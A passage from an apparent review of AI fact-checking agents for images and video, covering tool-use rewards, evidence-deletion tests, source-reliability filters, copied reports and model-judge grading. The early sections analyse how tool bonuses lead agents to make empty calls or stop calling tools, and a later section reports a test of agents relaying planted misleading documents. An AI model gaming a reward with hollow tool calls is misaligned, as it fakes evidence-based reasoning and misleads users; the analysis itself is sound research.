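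A penalty that large would also discourage useful searches on hard videos while still rewarding empty calls on easy ones. As an invented example, suppose a right verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, and using a tool adds 0.5 if the verdict is right and subtracts 2 if it is wrong. On a hard video, a useful search raises the chance of a right verdict from 40% to 60%. That adds 0.4 points for the verdict, but the tool term subtracts 0.5 on average, so searching lowers the expected score by 0.1. On an easy video where the model is right 95% of the time, an empty call adds 0.375 on average.

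FactGuard's training method can also magnify a small bonus, because it scores each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward is from the average for that video. If all eight attempts are right and four of them used a tool, the tool bonus is the only difference between their rewards. The four that used a tool then get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, whether the bonus is 0.5 or 0.01.

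Li and colleagues don't report how often FactGuard's calls were useful, so it isn't clear how often this happened. They had GPT-4o grade the reasoning behind correct verdicts, and FactGuard scored better than versions of the model without tools or without the training. But the grades may not distinguish useful calls from empty ones, because the record shows a call followed by a right answer in both cases.

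Ma and colleagues tested a reward of this kind by adding a bonus of 0.1 for calling the tool and answering correctly, with no penalty. Qwen3-VL hardly changed, but Qwen2.5-VL called the tool much more often, including on questions it could already answer. Its calls corrected more wrong answers but also made more right ones wrong. On questions it couldn't answer without the tool, its calls succeeded only modestly more often.

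The same incentive doesn't always produce more tool calls. In *FaithEyes*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that writes code to crop and edit images, and tried giving it a tool bonus only when its answer was right. The agent almost stopped making calls, and at times about 18% of its calls failed to run. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that this bonus doesn't reward working code when the answer is wrong.

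The break-even calculation doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the call is harmless. If a right answer earns 1, the bonus is $b$, and a call lowers the chance of being right by $d$, then calling pays only if

$$(p-d)(1+b) > p, \qquad\text{or}\qquad d < \frac{pb}{1+b}.$$

The bonus here was at most 0.2. For a question that the model gets right 60% of the time, a call that lowers its chances by more than 10 percentage points reduces its expected reward even with the bonus, and clumsy code could plausibly do that. A reward based on right answers can therefore teach a model to make pointless calls or to stop calling the tool, depending on how well it uses the tool at first.

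### Taking the evidence away

In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rely on evidence when fact-checking, though only with text. The model receives a claim and numbered sentences, and returns a verdict with the numbers of the sentences it relied on. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again, repeating the process for four rounds. Once the evidence is gone, the model should answer "not enough information".

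Their main measure, Immediate Sensitivity, is the share of the original accuracy that disappears after one deletion:

$$IS = 1 - \frac{a_1}{a_0},$$

where $a_0$ is accuracy with all the evidence and $a_1$ is accuracy after the first deletion. Accuracy here always means agreement with the original label, supported or refuted, so it should fall to zero. The last two columns below are calculated from the rates that Deng and colleagues report for claims from FEVER, the Wikipedia-based dataset.

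| Still gives the original right verdict (%) | All evidence | After one deletion | After four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 | 39.3 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 20.1 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.2 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 46.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2 | 85.8 | 85.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on claims and their evidence produced the best model in the table by accuracy alone. That model was also the least affected by removing the evidence, with an Immediate Sensitivity of only 10.75%.

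A model's verdict may not depend on the sentence it cites, and reading the answer won't reveal this. For the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, the researchers deleted the supporting sentence the model had cited. The model kept its verdict and cited another sentence instead. A reader could discover that the second sentence doesn't support the claim, but only the deletion shows that the verdict didn't depend on the first.

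A model that keeps its verdict after one sentence is deleted may still be using the evidence, because another sentence may support the claim just as well. This may explain some of GPT-4o-mini's results, which kept falling as more sentences were deleted. It is less likely to explain the results of the fine-tuned model, whose accuracy barely changed between the first deletion and the fourth.

The training data may also explain why that model didn't change its answer. Deng and colleagues left out claims labeled "not enough information", so the model saw no examples that called for that verdict and may have learned never to give it. But it still had to choose between "supported" and "refuted", and it chose correctly about 86% of the time, probably by using memory, the remaining sentences or clues in the wording of the claim.

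Using memory usually gave the right verdict here, so it isn't necessarily a mistake. But it is a serious weakness for claims about recent events, where the model's memory may be out of date and new evidence should overrule it.

The models in this study are small or old by current standards, and they were given their evidence rather than having to search for it. The method would also suit an agent that checks images or videos. A researcher could replace the newspaper page with one carrying a different date, or swap the requested frames for others, and see whether the verdict changes. EviScene's ablations are similar, but they remove a whole group of tools before the agent starts, so they don't show whether any particular result affected a verdict.

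### Rewarding calls that help

CodeV's training rewards relevant tool results as well as right answers. A separate model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, is given the question and the tool's output, but not the agent's reasoning, and judges whether the output helps answer the question. The agent can also lose points for misusing the tool. Compared with rewarding accuracy alone, this training raised average accuracy from 67.5% to 69.7% on perception tests and from 51.2% to 54.2% on reasoning tests. Under the accuracy-only reward, the agent had increasingly answered without tools.

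CodeV's higher rate of relevant crops is partly expected, since its training rewarded almost the same thing that the evaluation measured. Its reaction to blank crops is better evidence, because it was not trained on altered images.

Liu and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring that another model be able to answer the question from the crops alone. An agent could satisfy this by "cropping" the entire photograph, so they multiplied the reward by a second term that favors small crops. Without that term, the agent started selecting very large areas. With both terms, a judge could answer 75.9% of V\* questions from the crops, compared with 41.0% for Pixel-Reasoner, which they built on.

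Even so, replacing the new agent's crops with wrong ones lowered its accuracy on V\* by only 3.66 points. The drop was statistically significant and larger than Pixel-Reasoner's (1.64 points), but small given that the original crops usually contained the answer. The reward improved the agent's crops much more than its reliance on them. Liu and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between how faithful an agent's visual reasoning was and how accurate it was.

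FaithEyes counts helpful calls and also tells the agent which ones they were. After each call, the same model, with a different prompt, judges whether the new image helps and explains why. The agent reads this verdict before continuing, and unhelpful images are left out of its context. The tool reward is

$$r_{\text{tool}} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{fail}} + n_{\text{unhelpful}}}{n_{\text{tool}}},$$

where $n_{\text{tool}}$ is the number of calls, $n_{\text{fail}}$ the number that failed to run, and $n_{\text{unhelpful}}$ the number judged unhelpful. The agent earns it whether or not the final answer is right.

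Wang and colleagues tested each part by removing it. The last three columns give the share of correct answers with at least one helpful crop, counting only runs that produced crops. A much larger model was the judge, and the researchers kept the unhelpful images so that filtering couldn't inflate the scores.

| Version of FaithEyes | Accuracy on perception tests (%) | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
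|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 79.4 | 86.7 | 76.2 | 53.1 |
| Without feedback on usefulness | 77.8 | 78.8 | 57.0 | 15.7 |
| Without the reward for helpful calls | 78.1 | 75.5 | 40.8 | 9.8 |
| Without either | 76.1 | 72.2 | 33.5 | 4.6 |

On the largest images, the share with a helpful crop rose from 4.6% to 53.1%, but average accuracy on the perception tests rose only 3.3 points. Better-aimed tool calls also reduced computation. FaithEyes used about 14,300 tokens per question on HR-Bench 8K, including its own judging, while CodeV used about 31,100.

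The reward still doesn't depend on whether the agent needed the crop, so a relevant crop earns the full bonus even if the agent could have answered without it. Because the reward is a proportion, the agent gains nothing by making several such crops, and it settled at about one per question.

Deng and colleagues train a text fact-checking model to depend on its evidence. Each training claim appears twice, once with all the sentences and once without those that settle it, and the model learns to answer "not enough information" in the second case. They first use three other models to search for supporting sentences that the original annotators missed, so that these can be removed too.

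| | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning (%) | Accuracy, trained with deletions (%) | Immediate Sensitivity, ordinary → with deletions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.2 | 95.7 | 10.8 → 99.1 |
| SciFact | 90.0 | 89.4 | 9.8 → 92.2 |
| Climate-FEVER | 84.5 | 74.9 | 3.9 → 95.6 |
| Check-COVID | 87.9 | 88.9 | 9.2 → 92.6 |

The near-perfect score on FEVER is unsurprising because the model was trained on almost the same test. The other three datasets, which cover science, climate and COVID-19, are more informative because the model had no training on them. It still responded strongly when the evidence was removed, and on two of them its accuracy stayed within about a point of the ordinary model's. On Climate-FEVER, where the evidence consists of isolated sentences from several sources, accuracy fell by almost ten points.

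## How are retrieved sources filtered for reliability?

Systems that check images and videos mostly filter sources with a fixed rule about types of website, or by asking a model to assess the publisher's reliability. None of the image and video checkers below comes with a test of its filter alone, so we don't know how much filtering improves their verdicts. Researchers have run such tests on two other methods, but only with text.

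Reliability is separate from relevance, which is whether a page bears on the claim, and search mostly measures relevance. A search for the caption of the Harrowford flood photograph would match a blog that repeats "Harrowford this morning, 14 October 2026" better than the newspaper article from March 2019, because the blog shares more words with the caption. A reliable page can also be irrelevant, like the Getty Images and Human Rights Watch pages that AgentFact cited for the supposed photograph of condemned politicians.

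Filters against leakage, which stop an agent from copying a professional's verdict, can make the evidence less reliable. Xu and colleagues, who built AgentFact, drop any page whose address contains a string such as "snopes", "politifact" or "fullfact", though they acknowledge that these sites have high authority. Their list also includes "opensecrets", which removes a site that tracks money in American politics and would be a good source for many claims. A tool for the public would have no reason to exclude any of these sites.

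### Excluding types of website

FactProbe, the search tool in the video-checking agent FactGuard, uses the simplest filter. It sends the model's query to a commercial search service and keeps only the organic results, which are the ranked links without the advertisements. It then drops social media and other user-generated pages, and compiles the titles, snippets and links of the top results into a short report.

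Li and colleagues call these rules "reliability heuristics", but the report contains no reliability score. A national newspaper and a week-old site of invented stories both pass the filter, and the model can tell them apart only by their names and links.

The model may also rely too heavily on the search results, because its prompt describes reliable sources and webpage reading, but it receives only snippets. A snippet is usually a sentence or two, and it may leave out the date or quote a claim that the rest of the page refutes.

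FactProbe's rule against social media makes video harder to check, because the original upload is often on social media. In one case from Xu and colleagues, a post claimed that a photograph showed Bono, Paul McCartney and Freddie Mercury performing together at Live Aid in 1985. The human fact-checker found the photograph genuine, partly on the evidence of a YouTube video of Bono and Mercury singing into the same microphone, which FactProbe's rule would presumably exclude. AgentFact wrongly answered "false". It had found reports that McCartney and Bono's band had each played at Live Aid, but none that the three had performed together.

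A better rule would judge a page by what it is supposed to prove. An anonymous account is a poor authority on what a clip shows, but if the platform dates the account's upload to 2019, that is good evidence that the clip existed by then. This may be all a checker needs for an out-of-context video.

Li and colleagues don't test FactGuard without the source rules, so its accuracy tells us nothing about whether they help.

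### Ratings of outlets

A system can instead look up each publisher in a list of ratings. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, to judge the sources that three chatbots retrieved for real users' questions. A model first sorted the websites by type. Only news, scientific, government, encyclopedic and archive sites went on to the rating stage, so blogs, social media, shops and charities were not rated.

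The counts below include repeat retrievals of the same site, and the percentages in the fourth column are calculated from them.

| Model | Questions | Sites retrieved | Sites with a rating | Highly credible, of those rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Factual | 3,023 | 660 (22%) | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Analytical | 4,771 | 778 (16%) | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Factual | 8,221 | 1,170 (14%) | 63.2% |
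| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Analytical | 10,162 | 747 (7%) | 70.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Factual | 11,201 | 2,234 (20%) | 67.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Analytical | 18,262 | 2,366 (13%) | 71.7% |

GPT-5.4's 77% applies to only about a fifth of the sites the model retrieved. Some of the others have no rating because they were the wrong type of site, and some because Media Bias/Fact Check doesn't list them. The published counts don't separate these two groups.

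Ceron and colleagues warn that the ratings are limited to Western sources and that a study in another language would need a different list. This is a serious problem for checking images, which often come from local outlets far from where they go viral. A filter that drops every unrated site would probably lose the Harrowford newspaper, while one that keeps them all lets in the invented sites.

Better-rated sources were not associated with more accurate answers in this study. Gemini had the lowest share of highly credible sources on factual questions but the highest factuality score with search (0.916, against 0.896 for GPT-5.4 and 0.852 for Claude). The study compared only three models, which differ in many other ways, and an automatic fact-checker produced the scores. Ceron and colleagues used the ratings only to describe what the chatbots retrieved. Testing the ratings as a filter would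 require removing the low-rated pages and running the same model again.

### Asking the model

AgentFact gives a model each source's web address or domain, and the model labels the source reliable, unreliable, satire or unsure. The prompt instructs the model to consider whether the site practices professional journalism, appears in databases of misinformation, or often fails fact-checks. However, the prompt doesn't include those databases or any search results about the site, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training. This should work for the prompt's own examples, CNN and the satirical site The Onion, but it is much less dependable for a small local newspaper or a site that appeared after the model was trained.

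The model also recommends whether to trust each source's information, look for strong corroboration, or apply "reverse use", which treats a claim's appearance on the site as a sign that the claim is doubtful. Reverse use is justified only if the site is more likely to publish a claim when it is false than when it is true. Many unreliable sites copy true stories as readily as false ones, so their reports should not count as evidence for or against a claim.

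The labels then go to the model that does the reasoning, which has to take them into account when sources conflict. Its prompt also lets it add "reliable evidence" from its own knowledge, with a source and a link, but this evidence never goes through the reliability check, and the link could be invented.

Xu and colleagues measured what several parts of AgentFact contribute, but they used an earlier version with no reliability check. That version got 57.0% of verdicts right, compared with 57.8% for the final one. They caution that the two results aren't directly comparable, so even this small gain may have come from something other than the check.

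*From Manipulation to Mistrust* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes FakeAgent, a video checker that takes the top five results from "trusted domains". The paper doesn't list these domains. The prompt for the search step only tells the model that it is skilled at finding evidence from reputable sources, so the choice may be largely up to the model.

According to the paper, another component, the locator, then filters the results for relevance, not reliability. But its prompt describes the somewhat different job of using the evidence to find the suspicious parts of the video.

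Removing all outside evidence lowered FakeAgent's accuracy from 67.98% to 63.49%. This drop measures the benefit of searching, not of choosing trusted sites. It may overstate the benefit of searching, because Zeng and colleagues built their test from events that PolitiFact and a Chinese rumor-refuting platform had already checked, and they don't mention excluding those fact-checks from the search results.

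### Trusting the pages that agree

A system can also estimate credibility without any information about the publishers. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to pages that resemble the other pages in the search results. It scores each page by its estimated closeness to a hypothetical "true" document.

Let $e_i$ be the expected squared distance between the embeddings of page $i$ and the true document. The page's credibility is

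$$s_i = \frac{1}{e_i}.$$

Nobody has the true document, so $e_i$ has to come from the distances between pages. If the pages' errors are unrelated, the expected squared distance between two pages is the sum of their distances from the truth, $\delta_{ij} = e_i + e_j$. Three pages give three such equations, and solving them gives

$$e_i = \frac{\delta_{ij} + \delta_{ik} - \delta_{jk}}{2}.$$

Suppose pages A and B are 2 apart, and page C is 5 from each of them. Then $e_A = (2 + 5 - 5)/2 = 1$, $e_B$ is also 1, and $e_C = (5 + 5 - 2)/2 = 4$. A and B each get a credibility of 1, and C gets 0.25.

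That is a good result if C is the page with the mistake. But if A and B are blogs that took the false Harrowford caption from the same post, and C is the newspaper article from 2019, the method rates the hoax as four times more credible than the true account. This happens because the equations assume that the sources' errors are unrelated, which is false when sources copy. If A and B were identical, the distance between them would be zero, so $e_A$ would be zero and the credibility of both would be infinite.

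Adila and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, saying that the method can fail when more than half of the retrieved pages are unreliable. They expect this to be rare, but it may be common in the first hours of a viral hoax, when few people have published anything except the false caption.

Unlike the filters above, this one was tested with and without the scores. In one version, the scores change how much attention the model gives each page, while the questions and pages stay the same.

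| Correct answers (%), without → with scores | HotpotQA | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 43.0 → 48.4 | 60.3 → 61.1 | 59.7 → 61.4 | 74.1 → 74.6 |
| Mistral Nemo | 45.6 → 53.9 | 57.5 → 59.2 | 55.8 → 60.9 | 72.8 → 74.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 26.6 → 36.8 | 48.8 → 55.9 | 42.7 → 45.6 | 58.8 → 57.9 |

Accuracy rose in eleven of the twelve comparisons. Another version puts the scores in the prompt, runs the model several times and picks the answer closest to the others. It often did even better, but some of that gain could come from the repeated runs.

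These are ordinary factual questions, and the unhelpful pages were probably off-topic more often than false, so the scores may have improved relevance more than reliability. In a further experiment, Adila and colleagues replaced the correct answer in a growing share of the pages with a wrong one of the same kind. This is closer to misinformation, since a false caption is often a true one with the date changed. As the share of altered pages grew, they became harder to tell apart from the true pages by distance, and the method's advantage weakened.

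### Investigating the publisher

Historians and journalists practice source criticism, which includes checking who published something and whether that publisher has been trustworthy before. Michael Schlichtkrull's *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (2024) automates part of this by having a model write a background check on each outlet.

In the simplest version, the model gets the outlet's name and lists everything it knows about the outlet, including any failed fact-checks. Like AgentFact's labels, this list comes from the model's memory. The fuller version also searches for evidence about the outlet, and the model uses the results to update the check.

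*MEDIAREF* (2026) is a public collection of checks on media outlets. They cover topics such as an outlet's history, ownership, political bias and record with fact-checkers. Unlike a bare label of "unreliable", they link to supporting evidence, so a reader who doubts an assessment can look into it.

*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) tested whether models act on this kind of information. The test had 60 invented cases about finance, health, law, politics, charities and useless products. In each, an agent doing research for a user found a misleading document and had to decide whether to include it in a summary. Some runs added a sentence refuting the document, a critical background check on its source, or both. These are the averages across 19 models, calculated from the published rates.

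| Information given to the model | Misleading documents passed on to the user |
|---|---|
| The document alone | 88% |
| With a refutation | 39% |
| With a background check | 15% |
| With both | 5% |

The background check worked better than the refutation for every model. It cut the share of documents that GPT-4.1 passed on from 90% to 25%, and the share that Claude Sonnet 4 passed on from 61.7% to 1.7%, but Gemma 3 27B still passed on half. Larger models weren't consistently better at using the warnings.

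This is strong evidence that models respond to a clear warning about a source, but much weaker evidence that background checks would improve fact-checking. Every document in the test was misleading and every check was negative, so a model that rejected everything would have got a perfect score. A fairer test would include honest documents from little-known publishers and measure how many the model wrongly discards.

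Schlichtkrull also wrote the checks for the test instead of retrieving them, so the results don't show how often a real search would find the damaging facts. A new site may have no history to find. Fake charities, for example, often appear right after a disaster, when users want to give quickly and there is little evidence about anyone. The models relayed almost all of the charity scams when they had only the document.

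Background checks also take more work than the other methods, since each new publisher needs its own searches. The pages those searches return have to be reliable too. A check may also cite other background checks as evidence, so an error about one outlet could spread to others.

### Three reports or one?

Good sources can still mislead a system that counts them wrongly. Suppose a newspaper is four times as likely to report a flood in Harrowford if it happened as if it didn't. Its report then favors the claim 4 to 1. If three newspapers each send their own reporter, and one reporter's mistake doesn't make the others' more likely, the ratios multiply:

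$$4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64.$$

The three reports together favor the claim 64 to 1. But if two of the newspapers copied the first without checking, their reports would have appeared whether or not the first was right. Each copy contributes a ratio of 1, and the total stays at

$$4 \times 1 \times 1 = 4.$$

If a claim started at even odds, three independent reports would raise its probability to 98.5%, and three copies of one report to only 80%. The difference is larger for a less plausible claim. If the odds started at 4 to 1 against the flood, three independent reports would raise its probability to 94%, and three copies to only 50%.

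Many reports fall between these extremes. Suppose three reporters phone the same police spokesperson, whose statement favors the claim that there was a flood by 4 to 1. Each reporter independently passes on the statement correctly 90% of the time and otherwise prints the opposite. One report of a flood then favors the claim by about 2.8 to 1, and three matching reports favor it by almost 4 to 1. The extra reports help establish what the spokesperson said, but no number of them can make the flood more certain than the statement itself does.

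Counting each source once is right for copies but too strict for partly dependent reports. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) points out that most earlier tests of how language models combine evidence used repeated items, for which this rule is enough.

Repeated news reports are easy to mistake for independent confirmation because many outlets republish agency stories and press releases. When FactGuard checked whether basketball fans had cheered an injury, its reasoning relied on "multiple sources confirming the event". The claim was true, but the reasoning included no check that the sources were independent. The reliability filters don't solve this problem, and one of them makes it worse.

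| Filter | Effect on three copies of one agency story |
|---|---|
| FactProbe's exclusion rules | Nothing in the rules removes the extra copies |
| Outlet ratings | Each copy gets the rating of the outlet that printed it |
| AgentFact's labels | Each copy gets a label based on its web address |
| CrEst | The copies make one another look more credible |
| Background checks | May reveal that the outlets share an owner, but not that one article copies another |

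Comparing texts for similarity is not enough to detect copies. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) finds that, when similarity is measured with embeddings, independent reports of an event are nearly as similar to the original article as rewrites are. A system that merged similar articles would therefore discard independent confirmation along with the copies. The paper instead links rewrites by the names and quotations that articles share. This makes sense because a rewrite often keeps the original's quotations, while an independent reporter will usually have talked to other people. The method could still mistake independent reports of the same press conference for copies.

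Pictures need the same care, since reverse image search is designed to find copies. Twenty pages with the Harrowford photograph and the same false caption may all go back to one post. AgentFact has a step that could help, which sorts the images it finds into near-duplicates of the original, different pictures of the same event, and unrelated pictures. A near-duplicate can reveal an earlier date or another caption, but it isn't independent confirmation of the event. A photograph of the same flood from another angle is much better evidence that the event happened, if someone else took it. However, AgentFact uses these categories to look for edited pictures and false captions, not to count independent sources.

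## How is a system's reasoning graded, and can the grade be trusted?

Researchers grade these systems by comparing the verdict with a label, comparing the evidence with a reference, or having another model grade the reasoning. Labels and references give fairly dependable grades, but they cover only part of the reasoning. A model judge can assess all of it, but only if it sees what the system saw. FactGuard and EviScene report no comparison between their model judges and human graders.

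### What a real/fake label hides

Comparing a system's verdicts with labels is easy to do and repeat, but it doesn't measure reasoning. A single real/fake label also doesn't show which kinds of deception the system can recognize.

Braun and colleagues reviewed 51 papers on misleading video and found that 42 of the algorithms predict only a real/fake label. Of the 27 datasets the papers introduce, 19 label videos only as real or fake, although three of these add a category for videos that debunk false claims. Five of the eleven kinds of deception in the review have no separate label in any dataset: staged scenes, one-sided facts, dubbed speech, impersonation and emotional presentation.

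In one of the reviewed papers, Braun and colleagues trained a detector on real/fake labels but scored it separately on each kind of deception. Its ROC-AUC was a perfect 1.0 for generated content but 0.5, no better than guessing, for changed names. They suspect that the detector learned to recognize traces of AI generation instead of misinformation.

When a detector catches some kinds of fake much better than others, its overall score depends mostly on the mix of fakes in the test. A detector that caught every generated fake but missed every fake made by changing a name would have 80% recall on a test where 80% of the fakes were generated, and 20% recall on a test where 20% were.

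The review also found 21 papers that explain how their method should detect a particular kind of deception, but 15 of them tested it only on datasets that don't label the kind of deception. None of the 51 papers lists coarse labels among its limitations. One researcher did most of the classifying for the review, so another might have drawn the categories differently. The review also covers work only through the end of 2025, before agents such as FactGuard appeared.

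Even a simple label can be ambiguous. *FakeSV-VLM* (2025), which presents a trained video detector, includes a TikTok video connected to the rumor that Pfizer's chief executive said COVID-19 vaccines contain microchips. The footage was authentic, but people misinterpreted it to spread a false story. The correct label is "real", so a model that answered "fake" because the rumor is false would be marked wrong, however good its reasoning was.

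A small hand-labeled sample can show some of what the main label leaves out. For *FakeSV-VLM*, researchers sorted 100 test videos by whether the picture, the text, both or neither was misleading. The detector put 82 of them in the same category as the researchers did, including 48 of the 56 real videos and 7 of the 10 in which both were misleading.

A correct label is also a weak test of whether the evidence is sufficient. Zhao and colleagues took videos that SIEVE's verifier misjudged from the description alone and recorded how many pieces of evidence it needed before its answer became right and stayed right. Four were enough for 53.6% of these videos on FakeSV and 55.5% on FakeTT. A little evidence can therefore move a trained classifier to the right label, but the same evidence might not convince a reader that the verdict is correct.

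### Six questions about each video

*From Detection to Understanding* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single label with up to six multiple-choice questions per video. Its benchmark, MisVideoQA, has 5,235 questions about 1,174 videos. Some of the videos are genuine or debunking, and the rest cover ten kinds of deception, such as altered audio, faulty logic and invented events. At least three experts had to agree on each video's category.

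The model first answers questions that require it to describe what the video shows, then reason about the content and name the kind of deception, if any. Later questions cover the emotion the video conveys, the publisher's intention and the method of persuasion.

Zeng and colleagues also built MisAgent, in which one agent describes the video, another searches for outside evidence and considers the publisher's motives, and a third weighs the findings over several rounds. The results below compare MisAgent using the model InternVL-3-38B with the same model answering directly.

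| Correct answers (%) | Model alone | MisAgent |
|---|---|---|
| What the video shows | 92.72 | 94.21 |
| Reasoning about the content | 90.60 | 92.75 |
| Kind of deception | 60.05 | 60.26 |
| Emotion | 81.03 | 89.83 |
| Publisher's intention | 71.48 | 83.48 |
| Method of persuasion | 72.72 | 77.19 |
| All questions | 75.59 | 80.75 |

MisAgent describes videos very well but names the kind of deception only 60% of the time. This gap is the most useful result here, and a real/fake label would hide it. Searching for evidence helped MisAgent name the deception correctly in only two or three more questions, out of about 1,170. In one case, a video linked a solar flare to viewers' headaches and insomnia. MisAgent correctly answered what the video said about the flare's effects on Earth, then classified the video as real when the answer key said "knowledge error".

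About 90% of MisAgent's overall gain came from the questions on emotion, intention and persuasion, which are the hardest to grade objectively. For example, a publisher can want both money and political influence, but only one option counts as correct. The model Qwen-VL-Max wrote the questions and answers, and the expert check that Zeng and colleagues describe focuses on the first three questions in each series. Some of the gain may therefore reflect closer agreement with Qwen-VL-Max rather than better reasoning.

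The questions can also reveal part of what a fact-checker would have to discover. One asks what inconsistency there is between the on-screen text and the known facts about Volodymyr Zelenskyy, so the model doesn't have to notice that there is one.

The prompt can change a model's scores a great deal. InternVL-3.5-14B got 16.93% of the persuasion questions right when it answered directly, which is worse than guessing among four options, and 48.66% when prompted to work through the video in steps. Zeng and colleagues say that MisAgent improves explanations, but they scored only the multiple-choice answers.

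### What reference evidence can miss

A grader can also check whether a system found the evidence that a human found, as in FEVER and AVerImaTeC. This catches many lucky guesses, but it can penalize a system that proves the same point from a different source.

Zhang and colleagues grade Fact-R1, the video checker without tools, against a narrower reference. They use GPT-4o-mini to check whether the model's reasoning about each fake from FakeVV identifies and describes the altered detail in the title.

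This test is much more specific than a real/fake label, but a model can pass it with invented evidence. In the earlier example of a title that moves a minister's visit from Berlin to Madrid, a model might write that the city can't be Madrid because a German police car is visible, even though no car appears in the video. A grader that only compares the reasoning with the known answer would accept this, because the model correctly identified the city as the false detail.

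Fact-R1's training also rewarded it for naming the changed detail, so a good result on this test is partly expected. Zhang and colleagues applied the test only to fakes that a model had already flagged correctly, so it doesn't measure how often a model invents a false detail in a genuine video.

### FactGuard's judge doesn't see the video

Li and colleagues wanted a grade for the whole of FactGuard's reasoning, so they asked GPT-4o to score it from 0 to 1 on three qualities:

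- Faithfulness: whether the reasoning keeps to the inputs or invents information.
- Consistency: whether the steps follow from one another.
- Insight: whether the model identifies common patterns or signs of misinformation.

The printed prompt has fields for the question, the transcript, and FactGuard's verdict and reasoning, but not for the video frames or search results. The reasoning may describe the frames and results, but GPT-4o is not given them separately to check those descriptions.

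This is a serious gap because FactGuard is meant to reduce invented visual and textual evidence. In the Kevin Durant example, the transcript mentions the cheering, so GPT-4o would rate FactGuard's description of a cheering crowd as faithful regardless of what the frames showed.

The missing evidence could also lower a score unfairly. If FactGuard correctly reports a fact from a web page but that fact isn't in the transcript, GPT-4o might count it as invented.

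Another problem with the insight scale is that it can reward an answer for mentioning a typical sign of misinformation without evidence. The bad answer about the Harrowford flood photograph said that the water looks computer-generated. A judge that can't see the picture can't refute this. Because the reasoning is consistent and mentions a common sign of fakery, it could score well on all three qualities.

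The prompt also tells GPT-4o that the verdict is "known to be correct", which could easily make weak reasoning look better. Li and colleagues don't report a run without this remark, so we don't know how much difference it makes.

### Grading only the right answers

The remark is true because Li and colleagues graded only answers with the right verdict, to keep wrong verdicts from distorting the assessment of the reasoning. The audit therefore can't show how often unsupported reasoning leads to errors.

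Suppose that a system checks 1,000 videos and gets 800 right, and that an accurate audit of those 800 finds unsupported reasoning in 80. Nobody audited the 200 wrong answers, so the result doesn't show how often their reasoning was unsupported.

| Wrong answers with unsupported reasoning | Error rate when reasoning is unsupported | Error rate when reasoning is supported |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 200 | 20 / 100 = 20% | 180 / 900 = 20% |
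| 160 of 200 | 160 / 240 = 67% | 40 / 760 = 5% |

Unsupported reasoning makes no difference to accuracy in the first row, but in the second it is a strong sign that the verdict is wrong. The audit would give the same score in both cases. Yao and colleagues avoided this problem by labeling the reasoning behind wrong answers as well as right ones.

Grading the reasoning only when the verdict is right still makes the comparison between systems unfair, because a larger share of a weak model's right answers are lucky guesses. As a rough illustration, suppose that a model either knows the answer or flips a coin. The untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets 55.6% of FakeSV verdicts right without tools, so about 80% of its right answers would be lucky, compared with about 26% for FactGuard, which gets 79.3% right. FactGuard's reasoning would then score better on average partly because its verdicts are more accurate,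 which was already clear from checking them against the labels. The systems are also right about different videos, so the judge grades them on different material.

Li and colleagues conclude that training and tools both improved the reasoning and that FactGuard reasoned best, but their discussion ranks the systems without giving scores. In their 2026 ICML abstract, they say FactGuard is better in "both verification accuracy and reliability", again without figures. FactGuard may well reason better than the models it was compared with, but this audit is weak evidence that it does.

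### Do model judges agree with people?

The best direct evidence on fact-checking comes from the AVerImaTeC competition, where the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.31 with human scores, compared with about 0.50 between two human raters.

Disagreement between the two human raters explains only part of this. If their errors are equally large and unrelated, a judge that measured the evidence perfectly would correlate with either rater at $\sqrt{0.50}$, or about 0.71. FactGuard's judge also has a harder task than AVerImaTeC's, because it has no reference evidence to compare the answer with. EviScene's judge has reference material, which should help it recognize false or irrelevant grounds.

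Judge errors don't always matter for a comparison. Let $q$ be the true share of answers with good reasoning, $s$ the share of good answers that the judge passes, and $f$ the share of bad answers that it passes by mistake. The reported pass rate is

$$m = sq + f(1-q).$$

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of sound reasoning ($s = 0.9$) and 30% of flawed reasoning ($f = 0.3$) from each of two systems. If the true rates of sound reasoning are 50% and 60%, the reported rates will be 60% and 66%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, but the better system still ranks higher.

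The ranking can reverse if the judge is more lenient with one system. For example, the judge may miss more errors in system B's polished reports full of citations than in system A's short answers.

| | Truly good | Good answers passed | Bad answers passed | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60% | 90% | 20% | 62% |
| System B | 50% | 90% | 50% | 70% |

This is a concern for systems with tools because their answers usually look better sourced than those of a model working alone. In AVerImaTeC, the judge's agreement with people was uneven, and there was hardly any agreement about the winning team's evidence. The judge therefore needs to be checked against human graders separately for each system.

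Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. EVID-Bench, a video-checking benchmark, takes a vote among three. If each judge is wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time when their errors are unrelated, but still 20% of the time when they all make the same mistakes. Three judges that can't see the frames will probably share many mistakes about what the frames show.

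### Why one baseline has two scores

Even grades based on labels can't be ranked across papers that use the same dataset. FakingRecipe, an older detector that looks for signs of how someone made a video, gets 69.5% on FakeSV in FactGuard's table and 84.69% in SIEVE's.

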